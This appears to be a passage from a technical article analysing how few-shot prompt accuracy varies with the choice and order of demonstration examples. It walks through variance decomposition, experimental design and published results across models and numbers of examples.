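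That advice is stronger than the few-shot results justify. The count of wins has the same weakness as HELM's win rates, and most of the margins are tiny. The best method was more than 1.5% above average only on AG News and Emotion. On HellaSwag, every method was between 0.23% below average and 0.27% above it. The evidence better supports the weaker conclusion that the wording of the instruction makes little difference on most of these tasks once the prompt contains six examples.

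### What the definition leaves open

Ajith and colleagues define each sensitivity in a single sentence, and several details that affect the numbers are missing from the paper.

They don't say whether a new demonstration set also comes in a new order. Examples drawn at random have no natural sequence, and Li and colleagues point out that a new selection normally comes in a random order. If that happened here, selectional sensitivity includes some of the effect of order, and subtracting one published value from the other would not isolate the effect of choice. The diagram doesn't show whether the order changed, because the numbers 4, 5 and 6 only identify the examples.

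It is also unclear whether each task had one demonstration set that stayed fixed during reordering, or a different one for each seed, model or instruction. The choice matters because reordering can affect some sets more than others. Six film reviews with the same label have only one possible sequence of labels, while three positive and three negative reviews have 20. A bias towards the most recent label can therefore change the answers when the mixed set is reordered, but not when the single-label set is.

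Later researchers have dealt with this in different ways. Li and colleagues computed a standard deviation over ten orderings for each of ten sets, then averaged them so that no single set determined the result. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), a study of prompts whose demonstrations include written-out reasoning, used only five random orderings of one set. It then repeated the measurement on a second, independently drawn set to check that its conclusions still held.

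The number of test questions is missing too. One question counts for 1 percentage point on a test of 100 questions and 0.2 points on a test of 500. On a small test, a few borderline questions that flip between right and wrong can produce a noticeable standard deviation by themselves.

Even the standard deviation is ambiguous, because some software divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of draws, m, and some by m − 1. Dividing by m − 1 gives a result about 3% larger with 16 draws, which hardly matters, but about 12% larger with five draws, as in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*.

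To reproduce the numbers exactly, a reader would have to look for these details in the code that Ajith and colleagues released. The gaps matter little for their comparison of methods, provided that they treated every method the same way. The gaps matter more for comparisons with other studies. If selectional sensitivity were 7 points here and 3 points in another study, the difference could come from the models, the test size or the rule for ordering new sets.

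### Choosing a statistic

The standard deviation is just one way to summarise how much accuracy varies. Here are five statistics for the invented accuracies used earlier (62, 70, 71, 75 and 82%, with a mean of 72%).

| Statistic | Calculation | Result | What it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 214 ÷ 4 | 53.5 squared points | How much variation is there to divide among its causes? |
| Standard deviation | √53.5 | 7.3 points | How far from the mean does a typical draw fall? |
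| Range | 82 − 62 | 20 points | How far apart were the best and worst draws? |
| Worst case | lowest value | 62% | How badly did the unluckiest draw do? |
| Coefficient of variation | 7.3 ÷ 72 | 10.2% | How large is the spread compared with the mean? |

Variance is useful for calculation because the variances of independent effects add up, unlike their standard deviations. If two independent effects have standard deviations of 3 and 4 points, their variances are 9 and 16, so the total variance is 25 and the combined standard deviation is 5 points, not 7.

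Very different patterns can produce the same standard deviation. Fifteen draws at 80% and a sixteenth at 50% have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, almost the same as the five invented draws. Accuracy in the sixteen draws nearly always stays the same and occasionally collapses, while in the five it varies throughout. A user might respond to these patterns differently, for instance by checking for a collapse before using a prompt. Listing all 16 accuracies would show the difference and let readers compute any of the other statistics.

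The range shows the extremes, but it tends to grow with the number of draws. If accuracies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7.3 points, the expected range is about 17 points for 5 draws, 26 points for 16 draws and 30 points for 30 draws. Two studies can therefore report very different ranges for the same underlying variation. The range also has several names. According to *POSIX* (2024), which proposes its own index of prompt sensitivity, earlier work on templates used "performance spread" for the gap between the highest and lowest average performance.

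*Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (2022) gives an early example of the range. It tested GPT-2 with 30 random sequences of four demonstrations, and the best and worst sequences differed by more than 30 points in accuracy on all four tasks. If the accuracies followed a bell curve, a range of 30 points across 30 draws would correspond to a standard deviation of only about 7, close to the AG News figures in the table above.

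In that experiment, the worst case was more alarming than the range. On three of the four tasks, the worst sequence did worse than random guessing. It scored 10.0% on TREC, where guessing among the six labels would score 16.7%. Also on TREC, even the best ordering of nine of the 30 sets gave lower accuracy than randomly drawn examples. The worst case matters most to somebody who will write one prompt without labelled data to test it on. It is a fragile measurement, because it rests on one draw and can only stay the same or fall as a researcher adds more draws.

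The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, used it to study embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings. They tested six models on 11 datasets, with about 40 different instructions per dataset, and did not vary the demonstrations. They chose the coefficient because it has no units, which let them compare tasks scored in different ways. Its median was 2 to 6%, but the coefficient reached 30 to 45% for some combinations of model and task.

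The coefficient of variation for accuracy changes if a researcher counts wrong answers instead of right ones. The five invented draws have error rates of 38, 30, 29, 25 and 18%, with a mean of 28%. The standard deviation is still 7.3 points, but the coefficient of variation rises from 10.2% to 26%, even though nothing about the model has changed. Accuracies already share a common scale, so the standard deviation in percentage points is usually the safer choice for few-shot results.

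Hua and colleagues also measured whether a comparison between models would come out the same way with another prompt, which none of these five statistics describes. They ranked their models under each template, computed Spearman's correlation between the rankings for every pair of templates, and took the average. If a template lowers every model's score by five points, each model's standard deviation goes up but the ranking stays the same.

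Rankings can also change greatly when somebody chooses the prompts to favour a particular model. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen gave one embedding model its best instructions and the other five their worst. Any of the six could rank first this way, including one that came last with the default instructions. The changes were smaller when the favoured model had its best instructions and the others kept their defaults. For instance, one model rose from fifth to third.

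All the measures so far depend on scores alone, so they can miss changes in a model's answers. *POSIX* gives the example of two models that answer a question wrongly under every version of a prompt. One gives the same wrong answer each time, and the other gives a different one for each version. Both have an accuracy of zero on the question, although only the second model's answer depends on the version of the prompt.

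## Can the effect of choice be separated from the effect of order?

A researcher can only partly separate the effect of choice from the effect of order. They can measure how much average performance varies between demonstration sets and subtract that from the total variance. The remainder includes both the effect of order and its interaction with choice, since the same ordering may help one set and harm another. This interaction accounts for much of an apparent disagreement between two studies. Li and colleagues concluded that order matters about as much as choice, while Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, found that order often matters much less than other sources of randomness.

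### Two parts of the variance

Let M(S) be the mean accuracy of set S over all its orderings, V(S) the variance of its accuracy over those orderings, and μ the mean over all sets and orderings. The distance of any draw from the overall mean then has two parts:

A(S, π) − μ = [A(S, π) − M(S)] + [M(S) − μ]

The first bracket compares this ordering with the set's other orderings, and the second compares this set with other sets. Squaring the right-hand side gives the two squares plus twice the product of the brackets. For any one set, the second bracket is constant and the first averages to zero over the orderings, so the product averages to zero as well. Averaging over all draws leaves

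Var(A) = Var[M(S)] + mean of V(S)

This is the law of total variance. The first term is the set component, and the second is the average variance from reordering a set. The formula holds regardless of how the model works.

Selectional variance can include both terms. Ajith and colleagues probably used a new ordering as well as a new set for each selectional draw, in which case the variance of those draws estimates the whole of Var(A), while permutational variance estimates only the second term. Selectional variance would then be at least as large as permutational variance by construction, even if all sets were equally good on average.

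This probably explains why selectional sensitivity was higher in 60 of the 61 combinations of method and task. The one exception is consistent with this explanation, because two estimates from 16 draws each can easily come out slightly in the wrong order.

If new sets did come in new orders, subtracting the variances gives a rough estimate of the set component. Here are the figures for prompts without an instruction:

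| | AG News | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|
| Selectional standard deviation | 6.69 | 8.10 |
| Permutational standard deviation | 6.02 | 1.87 |
| Selectional variance | 44.8 | 65.6 |
| Permutational variance | 36.2 | 3.5 |
| Difference between the variances | 8.5 | 62.1 |
| Set component, as a standard deviation | 2.9 | 7.9 |

Reordering accounts for about 81% of the variance on AG News but only 5% on CosmosQA. Subtracting the standard deviations directly would have given 0.7 and 6.2 points, both too low.

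These estimates are rough because the published figures are averages over 13 models. Suppose one model has a set component of 4 points and an order effect of 3, so its selectional standard deviation is √(16 + 9) = 5. Another has a set component of 0 and an order effect of 9, so its selectional standard deviation is 9. The averages are 7 for selection and 6 for order, which give a set component of √(49 − 36) = 3.6 points, but the true average is 2. A set component calculated from averages is never below the true average, so 2.9 and 7.9 are upper limits, apart from sampling error. That error could be large if the researchers reordered only one set per task and that set happened to be unusual.

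Some sets do badly even in a good order, which is a more direct sign that the choice of examples has its own effect. For each of 30 sets from AG News, *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning* used 100 validation questions to pick the best of all 24 orderings. Reordering raised accuracy by an average of 8.1% over random demonstrations across the paper's four tasks, but GPT-2's accuracy with the chosen orderings on AG News still ranged from 32.7% to 79.6%.

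V(S) also differs between sets. *Data-Efficient Biomedical In-Context Learning* (2025) compared several ways of choosing three examples and tested each chosen set in all six orderings. On two tasks, a method that favours varied examples had both the highest median score and the narrowest spread. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) reviewed 415 papers, and some of the results it cites suggest that models are much less sensitive to order when the examples are good. Reordering a single set may therefore give a poor estimate of the average V(S).

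*Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) concludes that the model appears robust to the order of examples when the set is good, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper trained a program to pick eight example images for each test image, and shuffling the eight barely changed the overall result. Each test image had its own random shuffle, though, so many individual predictions could have changed, with the improvements and losses cancelling out in the average. The experiment shows only that the program's order was no better on average than a random one.

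### An example with nine accuracies

Suppose a researcher tests three sets in three orderings each and gets these accuracies (invented figures, in per cent):

| | Ordering 1 | Ordering 2 | Ordering 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 70 | 76 | 73 | 73 | 3.0 |
| Set 2 | 80 | 74 | 77 | 77 | 3.0 |
| Set 3 | 66 | 72 | 78 | 72 | 6.0 |
| Mean | 72 | 74 | 76 | 74 | |
| Standard deviation | 7.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 | | |

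The row standard deviations average 4.0 points and the column standard deviations average 3.95, so order and choice seem to matter equally.

But the sets hardly differ once we average over their orderings. The row means, 73, 77 and 72, have a variance of 7, mostly because of which orderings were sampled. The variances within the rows are 9, 9 and 36, with an average of 18. If the three orderings are a random sample from a much larger number, the choice of orderings alone gives a mean over three of them a variance of 18 ÷ 3 = 6. The set component is therefore about 7 − 6 = 1, a standard deviation of one point.

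The columns have larger standard deviations because the best set depends on the ordering. Set 2 scores 14 points higher than set 3 in the first ordering but one point lower in the third. The choice of set therefore matters to someone who has settled on the first ordering, but hardly matters to someone who will shuffle the examples at random.

The estimate of one point is very uncertain because it is based on only nine accuracies. But the example shows that the two sensitivities can be nearly equal even when the sets are almost equally good on average.

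### When an ordering means the same thing for every set

The columns of that table are comparable only if "ordering 1" means the same thing for all three sets. Suppose the first set contains reviews a, b and c, and the second contains d, e and f. Moving the third example to the front gives c, a, b and f, d, e. If the researcher drew the reviews at random, c and f share only their original position, so there is no reason for the move to have the same effect on both sets. If the researcher first sorted every set so that its only positive review came third, the move would put the positive review first in both.

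Statisticians call a design *crossed* when each condition means the same thing throughout, and *nested* when a condition has meaning only within its group. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' writing, includes both. Every model rates every response under every prompt, so responses, prompts and models are crossed. Repeated runs are nested, because the third run with one prompt has no special connection to the third run with another.

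A setting that means the same thing in every combination can have a main effect, which is the average change it makes across all the other settings. In *Mind the instructions*, Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) tested 1,536 combinations of settings such as model size, number of demonstrations and use of calibration. Using five demonstrations instead of two means the same thing in every combination, so its average effect is meaningful. They then counted each setting's interactions with the others, because a main effect is easy to interpret only when the setting has few interactions.

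In a crossed design, the variance of accuracy has three components: one for sets (σ²_set), one for orderings (σ²_order) and one for the interaction (σ²_int). If the effects are independent, an assumption that *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) states for a similar calculation, their variances add:

variance between sets in one ordering = σ²_set + σ²_int

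variance between orderings of one set = σ²_order + σ²_int

Both lines include the interaction. Keeping the ordering fixed removes the main effect of order from the selection figure, but not the interaction. Subtracting the second line from the first gives σ²_set − σ²_order, which equals the set component only if order has no main effect.

To estimate the interaction in the table of nine accuracies, take each accuracy, subtract its row mean and column mean, and add the overall mean. For the top left cell, this gives 70 − 73 − 72 + 74 = −1. The squares of all nine results add up to 84. Dividing by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 gives an interaction variance of 21. The other two components are

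σ²_set = variance of the row means − 21 ÷ 3 = 7 − 7 = 0

σ²_order = variance of the column means − 21 ÷ 3 = 4 − 7 = −3

A variance cannot be negative, but its estimate can be when the true value is small and there is little data. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) did the same kind of calculation with five crossed factors. It kept negative estimates while solving for the other components, then reported them as zero. It also notes that, with one observation per cell, the interaction cannot be separated from residual error. In a few-shot experiment that error includes item-level noise, so the 21 combines the interaction and the noise.

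Treating the orderings as nested gave a set variance of 1, and treating them as crossed gives 0, so the sets barely differ on average in either analysis. In a nested design, there is no main effect of order to estimate, and all the variance within sets is variance from order. In a crossed design, the researcher can estimate how much of that variance comes from some orderings being better in general and how much depends on the set.

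### Ten sets in ten orderings

Li and colleagues used a crossed design of this kind, with ten sets and ten orderings for each combination of model and dataset. They tested 15 models on classification and mathematics tasks, using the same test questions throughout each dataset. Classification prompts had twice as many demonstrations as labels, from 8 for AG News to 28 for DBPedia, and mathematics prompts had 8.

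Order sensitivity is the average standard deviation within rows, and selection sensitivity is the average standard deviation within columns. The paper argues that changing selection and order one at a time "isolates their marginal effects".

Across all models and datasets, order sensitivity averaged 1.97 points and selection sensitivity 2.25, which is 14% more. The table gives the averages over models for each dataset. In the two NYT tasks, models classify newspaper articles, by topic in one and by location in the other. GSM8K and MATH are collections of mathematics problems.

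| Dataset | Order | Selection | Selection ÷ order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 2.73 | 2.75 | 1.01 |
| DBPedia | 2.68 | 3.08 | 1.15 |
| MMLU | 1.72 | 2.06 | 1.20 |
| NYT Locations | 1.89 | 2.16 | 1.14 |
| NYT Topics | 2.29 | 2.23 | 0.97 |
| GSM8K | 1.39 | 2.20 | 1.58 |
| MATH | 1.68 | 2.23 | 1.33 |

For 13 of the 15 models, the ratio was between 0.98 and 1.42, with no steady trend as models got larger. The two outliers were GPT-5-nano at 0.85 and Gemma-3-27B at 1.67. Gemma's high ratio came mostly from two datasets: MMLU, with 9.3 points for selection and 5.3 for order, and GSM8K, with 4.4 for selection and 2.0 for order. On the other five datasets, neither figure was above 1.4.

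Li and colleagues conclude that order can be as important as choice, and they are right that reordering one set of examples typically changes accuracy about as much as replacing the set while keeping the permutation. However, both figures include the interaction between choice and order, so they do not establish that the two have separate effects of similar size.

Two very different situations would produce standard deviations of 1.97 and 2.25 points. If no ordering were better than any other on average across sets, the interaction would be 1.97 points and the set component √(2.25² − 1.97²) ≈ 1.1 points, so differences between the sets' averages would account for only 23% of the variance. If there were no interaction, the set component would be 2.25 points and the order component 1.97, and sets would account for 57%. The variances of the row means and column means would show which situation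 is closer to the truth, but Li and colleagues report only the averaged standard deviations.

The default order for classification groups the demonstrations by label. If every set had two examples of each label, as the number of demonstrations suggests, a given permutation would produce the same sequence of labels for every set. A model that favours the most recent label would then favour the same label each time, and some permutations could be better for all sets.

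For mathematics problems, the default order is alphabetical. A permutation that moves the alphabetically first problem to the end, for example, is unlikely to help consistently across sets. The mathematics tasks are therefore closer to a nested design, which makes subtracting the variances more reasonable. Subtracting them gives a set component of about 1.7 points on GSM8K and 1.5 on MATH, subject to the same warning about averages.

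In a truly nested design, the ratio could fall below 1 only through error or the way the figures are averaged, but in a crossed design it can also do so because some orderings are better for most sets. This may explain the result for GPT-5-nano on DBPedia, which is 6.1 points for order and 4.8 for selection. Taken at face value, those figures imply a main effect of order of at least 3.8 points. But averaging standard deviations instead of variances can also change which effect looks larger. In the table of nine accuracies, order has the larger average standard deviation (4.0 against 3.95), while selection has the larger average variance (21 against 18).

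### The search for a good ordering

Li and colleagues also tested whether a user could find a good ordering with labelled data. They tried 128 random permutations on a development set of up to 1,000 questions, kept the one with the highest accuracy, and tested it on 500 other questions. They compared its accuracy with the average and maximum accuracy of all 128 permutations on the same 500 questions.

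On classification tasks, 16 to 32 permutations were enough to reach more than 98% of the maximum. On the harder generation tasks, including GSM8K and MATH, 64 to 100 permutations were enough to reach more than 95%. About 250 development questions were enough in both cases.

Reporting accuracy as a percentage of the maximum makes the search look more effective than it was, because an average ordering already reaches most of that maximum. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.8% on average, 66.9% with the chosen ordering and 69.6% at the maximum. The average was already 94.5% of the maximum, and the search closed only 29% of the gap between them. The search helped the same model more on DBPedia, raising accuracy from 32.6% to 63.7%, with a maximum of 64.3%. For Gemma-7B on DBPedia, however, the chosen ordering scored 83.8%, slightly below the average of 84.7%.

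The paper describes the search in two conflicting ways. According to the main text, the researchers averaged each permutation's development accuracy over ten sets. That search can find only orderings that are good in general, so its success would be evidence of a main effect of order. The pseudocode in the appendix picks the best permutation separately for each set, which also takes advantage of the interaction. If the researchers followed the pseudocode, the gains don't show that any ordering is good for more than one set.

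Good orderings did not transfer between datasets. Over nine models, the best GSM8K permutation averaged 14.5% on MATH, compared with 14.8% for an average permutation and 18.8% for MATH's own best. The best MATH permutation averaged 40.0% on GSM8K, the same as an average permutation. Li and colleagues describe such orderings as fragile. A simpler explanation is that each permutation rearranges an alphabetical list of problems, so the same permutation has no common meaning across datasets.

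Even for one set and one dataset, there may be no single best ordering. *OptiSeq* (2025) put three AG News articles into all six orderings and found that the best one differed between test questions as well as between models. Accuracy over a test set averages out the differences between questions. The paper also found that accuracy varied across all the orderings of three examples by about 12 points when models generated sequences of software commands and about 17 when they classified text. It interprets this as a sign that order influences a model more than the choice of examples does. Changing only the order can't support that comparison, which also requires measuring the effect of changing the examples.

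### Averaging over other sources of randomness

The study by Pecher and colleagues starts from a problem with testing one factor at a time. If a researcher fixes one demonstration set and varies the order, the measured effect of order depends on which set was used. If everything varies at once, the researcher can't tell which factor caused the differences.

They considered four sources of randomness in few-shot prompting: how the data are split into training and test questions, which 1,000 training examples count as labelled, which of those become demonstrations, and their order. Their method examines one factor at a time. For order, it works as follows:

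1. Pick a random combination of the other three factors and keep it fixed.
2. Test the model with ten orderings. Record the mean and standard deviation of the ten scores.
3. Repeat the first two steps with 20 different combinations, making 200 tests in all.
4. Average the 20 standard deviations. This is the contributed standard deviation, c_std.
5. Compute the standard deviation of the 20 means. This is the mitigated standard deviation, m_std, which represents the other factors together.
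6. Run 200 more tests in which all the factors vary freely, and compute their standard deviation, gm_std.

The importance of the factor is then

importance = (c_std − m_std) ÷ gm_std

Pecher and colleagues count a factor as important if this value is above zero. They scored the models by macro F1, which gives each class a score based on missed cases and false alarms, then averages the scores across classes.

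For Flan-T5, a small Google model, changing the order of examples on SST-2 produced a standard deviation of 3.01 points when the other factors stayed fixed at one combination. That is more than the 2.24 points from varying everything at once. The average over many combinations was only 0.87 points, so the single combination must have been unusually sensitive to order. A single combination can also make an effect look too small. For Zephyr-7B on SST-2, the effect of example choice was 0.41 points in one combination and 0.74 on average.

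Pecher and colleagues describe this averaging as a way to remove the effects of interactions. It makes the estimate less dependent on one lucky or unlucky set, but the estimate still includes the interaction. The 0.87 is an average of standard deviations within rows. The 4.0 in the table of nine accuracies was the same kind of average, and there the estimated main effect of order was zero. To remove the interaction, a researcher would have to average each ordering's accuracies over the sets and then measure how much those averages differ. That is possible only if each ordering means the same thing in every set.

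The importance of order tended to rise with the number of classes:

| Task (classes) | Flan-T5 | LLaMA-2 13B | Mistral-7B | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (2) | −0.47 | −0.53 | −0.16 | −0.44 |
| CoLA (2) | −0.33 | 0.02 | −0.66 | −0.19 |
| MRPC (2) | −0.79 | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.15 |
| AG News (4) | −0.14 | 0.04 | 0.07 | −0.40 |
| TREC (6) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.12 | −0.42 |
| SNIPS (7) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
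| DBPedia (14) | – | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The scores average −0.28 on the three tasks with two classes and 0.07 on the other four. Flan-T5 has no score on DBPedia because it gave the same answer to every question. The importance of the choice of demonstrations averaged 0.25 for the three larger models, but for Flan-T5 it was below zero on three of the six tasks and as low as −0.66 on MRPC.

The importance of order also depended on the prompt format. Most experiments used a prompt that explained the task and listed the possible answers. Pecher and colleagues then tried three minimal formats, in which a review might be followed only by "Sentiment?" or "It was". With these formats, order became important in many cases where it had not been before. On SST-2, for example, order was unimportant with "Sentiment?" but important with "It was", where the answers were "terrible" and "great". The larger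 models, Mistral and Zephyr, were less affected by the format than Flan-T5.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

An importance below zero means that order has less effect than all the other factors combined, including changes to the test questions as well as to the demonstrations. Order can still have a large effect. Mistral's score of −0.16 on SST-2 classes order as unimportant, but reordering the demonstrations changed the model's result by a standard deviation of 8.6 points. Zephyr's score of 0.01 on DBPedia narrowly classes order as important, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Li and colleagues compared order with choice alone and kept the test questions fixed, so they measured the effect of order against fewer other sources of variation.

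The score is also hard to interpret because it subtracts standard deviations, so it isn't a share of the total even though it is divided by the total. Suppose order contributes a standard deviation of 3 points and the other factors contribute 4, for a total of √(9 + 16) = 5. The importance of order is then (3 − 4) ÷ 5 = −0.2, although order accounts for 9 ÷ 25 = 36% of the variance.

A factor's approximate share of the variance is c_std² ÷ (c_std² + m_std²). For Flan-T5 on SST-2, this gives 17% for order, 86% for the choice of demonstrations, 85% for the choice of labelled examples and 90% for the data split. These add up to about 280%, so the shares must overlap. Much of the overlap probably arises because changing the split or the pool of labelled examples also changes which demonstrations the model gets.

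When the share is calculated in the same way for every model and task, order accounts for an average of 31% of the variance in Pecher and colleagues' results on tasks with two classes and 55% on the others. Li and colleagues' classification tasks all had at least four classes. On those tasks, reordering accounts for between 40% and nearly all of the variance, depending on how much of it is interaction, which is compatible with Pecher and colleagues' 55%. The studies differ most over tasks with two classes, which Li and colleagues did not test.

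## How does the variance change with the number of examples, the model and the task?

Li and colleagues found that the choice and order of examples each produced an average standard deviation of about two points, in prompts with 8 to 28 examples and mostly small models. In other conditions, standard deviations have ranged from about 0.3 points to more than 17. On classification tasks, both effects usually shrink with more examples. Results on reasoning tasks are mixed. There seem to be no published measurements of either effect for the strongest models of late 2026.

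### From no examples to twenty

Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, measured how accuracy changes as a prompt grows one example at a time. They drew 20 examples at random, shuffled them, and tested the model with none, then with the first one, the first two and so on up to all 20. They did this for 20 shuffles of the same examples, then repeated the procedure with four more sets of 20, which gave 100 sequences for each combination of model and dataset. The eight models dated from 2023 or earlier and had 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Seven of the eight datasets were classification tasks with two or three labels.

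On average, most of the improvement came within the first eight examples, which agrees with earlier advice to use four or eight. But for individual sequences, accuracy kept jumping up and down all the way to 20 examples, and the best number of examples differed from one sequence to the next. Averaging over 20 sequences hides most of this scatter. Some of the jumps are probably due to chance, because each test had at most 256 questions.

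The experiment can't show how the effects of choice and order each change with the number of examples, because the cause of the scatter shifts from choice to order as examples are added. With one example in the prompt, shuffling a set changes only which example is used, so all the scatter comes from choice. With all 20, every shuffle of the set contains the same examples, so all the scatter comes from order.

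Whether one example was better than none depended on the example. On MNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, some single examples raised accuracy well above the score without examples and others lowered it well below. Nearly all the models and datasets showed this pattern, although earlier work had suggested that one example beats none even with a random label. A single example can carry only one label, so majority label bias is a likely cause of the losses. *Delta-KNN* (2025) gives a similar explanation for its results on detecting Alzheimer's disease, where one example was much worse than none under most selection methods. Performance on that task peaked at four examples and then fluctuated.

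Schoch and Ji also looked for examples that work well in any position. Using Llama-2-13B on one task, they scored 100 examples by the average accuracy associated with each, then built prompts from the six best and the six worst. Accuracy varied little within either group, whatever the order or number of examples. But random examples gave higher accuracy than the six best when the prompt contained more than one example. The six worst gave the same accuracy as no examples, so their variance was probably low because they had almost no effect on the model.

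### Hundreds or thousands of examples

Newer models accept prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples, which researchers call many-shot prompting. Random sets this large should differ less from one another in their mix of labels, and probably in other properties too. If a pool is split evenly between two labels, the share of positive examples in a random set of k has a standard deviation of 0.5 ÷ √k. That is 25 percentage points for four examples, 6 for 64 and 1.6 for 1,000.

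Large random sets of examples also overlap. Two random sets of 2,000 from TREC's 5,452 training examples share about 37% of their examples. Once a prompt contains the whole pool, only one set is possible, so the set component is zero. The number of possible orderings, however, grows with every added example.

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that the choice and order of examples both mattered less in long prompts. They tested models of about 7 billion parameters on five classification datasets with 6 to 151 labels. To test the effect of choice, they compared random examples with examples retrieved for each question because they shared words with it. On Banking-77, which sorts customers' messages to a bank, retrieval was 51.5 points better with one example but only 4.9 points better with 1,500. They also found that shuffling the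 examples changed fewer than half as many answers with 1,000 examples as with 10.

Neither figure is a variance. The first compares tailored examples with random ones, not random sets with each other. The second counts changes in individual answers, which can cancel out and leave accuracy the same. That count would also fall somewhat just because accuracy rose. An answer can differ between two runs only if at least one of them is wrong, so two runs can differ on up to 88% of the questions when both are 56% accurate, but on at most 24% when both are 88% accurate. Going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised the accuracy of one Llama-2 model by 36.8 points on average, which could account for much of the decline in changed answers.

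Random shuffles can also miss an ordering that matters. When Bertsch and colleagues sorted 1,169 examples by label, accuracy on a task with 151 labels fell by 25.7 points. With few examples, sorting made hardly any difference, because most labels appeared only once or twice. A random shuffle of 1,169 examples will almost never be sorted by label, so permutational variance could be tiny even when a user who pastes in a sorted spreadsheet would lose about 26 points of accuracy.

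*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reported similar results for larger models. It tested Llama 3.1 70B and two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 on 18 datasets, with 64 examples per prompt, and compared random selection with four other methods, such as picking the examples most similar to the question. These methods did significantly better than random selection in 18 of 216 comparisons. The 18 included 13 of the 60 comparisons on classification, but only 5 of the 156 on translation, summarisation and reasoning, about as many as chance would produce. However, the translation and summarisation comparisons used only three runs each, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement.

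Baek and colleagues also compared three ways of ordering the examples: at random, from most to least similar to the question, and from least to most similar. Average scores were within a point of each other on all four kinds of task. The researchers concluded that order does not affect these models, but the experiment shows only that neither similarity rule was better on average than a random order. Two random orderings of the same set could still have given different scores.

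On classification tasks, the effects of choice and order therefore both seem to shrink as the number of examples grows, probably because of the same averaging. Large random sets resemble one another, and randomly shuffling a large set spreads every label through the whole prompt. Deliberately selecting or sorting the examples undoes this, so either can still have large effects.

### Long prompts with worked solutions

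*Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, which used examples with written-out solutions supplied by the datasets, concludes that on reasoning tasks, order matters more as the number of examples grows. The table gives standard deviations in percentage points over five orderings, for the second of the paper's two example sets.

| Model and task | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 90 (geometry) or 128 (number theory) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
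| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.6 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

These figures support the conclusion only weakly. Qwen2.5-14B is the only model with a steady rise, and Qwen3-14B has none. A standard deviation from five orderings is typically off by about a third, so most of the differences within a row could be due to chance. The table does suggest that the effect of order doesn't fade on these tasks as it does in classification.

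Changing the solutions made a clearer difference than changing their number. When Llama-3.1-8B received solutions it had generated itself, its standard deviation on geometry fell to between 0.7 and 1.6 points. Its accuracy with 16 examples rose from 23.6% to 35.6%, even though all of those solutions ended in a wrong answer. The paper attributes this to a model's ability to make better use of reasoning that resembles its own.

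The choice of examples still mattered in long prompts. Averaged over five models, examples similar to the question gave better results than dissimilar ones on Banking-77, but worse results on geometry, number theory and questions about detective novels. Two geometry problems can look alike but need different methods, so a similar example may lead the model to the wrong method.

The same paper has one of the few tests of order on a recent commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It compared two orderings of the same examples, one in which the content changes smoothly from each example to the next and one in which it changes abruptly. On geometry with 16 examples, GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% with the smooth order and 72.7% with the abrupt one. With 128 examples, the scores were 75.1% and 74.5%. On number theory, the gap was 2.4 points with 16 examples and 3.2 with 128. Order could still matter for GPT-5.2,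 but its effect did not consistently grow with the number of examples. These gaps are not comparable to the standard deviations in the table, because the researchers built the two orderings to differ as much as possible in smoothness.

Training on prompts with many examples may not reduce the effect of order either. Gao and Gao expected that fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on such prompts would strengthen the attention heads that counteract recency bias. After 400 training steps, switching off these heads had about the same effect as in a copy trained on prompts with few examples.

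### Do stronger models vary less?

In 2022, *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning* compared GPT-2 with Ada and Babbage, two of the smaller GPT-3 models. Each model got five random sets of four examples. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy in percentage points, before and after contextual calibration. Amazon is a set of product reviews to classify as positive or negative.

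| Task | GPT-2 | Ada | Babbage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 9.3 → 12.0 | 17.5 → 4.0 | 14.0 → 6.1 |
| Amazon | 3.7 → 14.0 | 6.1 → 1.2 | 0.8 → 1.6 |
| SST-2 | 14.4 → 14.7 | 10.2 → 9.7 | 2.7 → 1.1 |
| TREC | 12.8 → 5.4 | 6.6 → 5.3 | 5.8 → 4.0 |
| Average | 10.1 → 11.5 | 10.1 → 5.1 | 5.8 → 3.2 |

Ada varied as much as GPT-2 without calibration, but after calibration the average variation fell steadily as the models got stronger. The researchers expected the largest GPT-3 to vary even less. The AG News results of Zhao and colleagues support this only after calibration. Some of the apparent stability also comes from high scores. Babbage was already 93% accurate on the Amazon reviews, so it had little room to vary.

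The benefit of choosing examples carefully shrank as well. A selection program trained on GPT-2 improved that model's accuracy by 5.8% on tasks outside its training. The same program improved Ada's accuracy slightly and that of larger GPT-3 models even less.

Among newer open models, size does not reliably predict how much results vary with the order of examples. Li and colleagues found that the standard deviation due to order fell from 2.2 points in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 1.2 in the 7-billion-parameter version, but rose from 1.8 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 2.8 in the 8-billion-parameter one.

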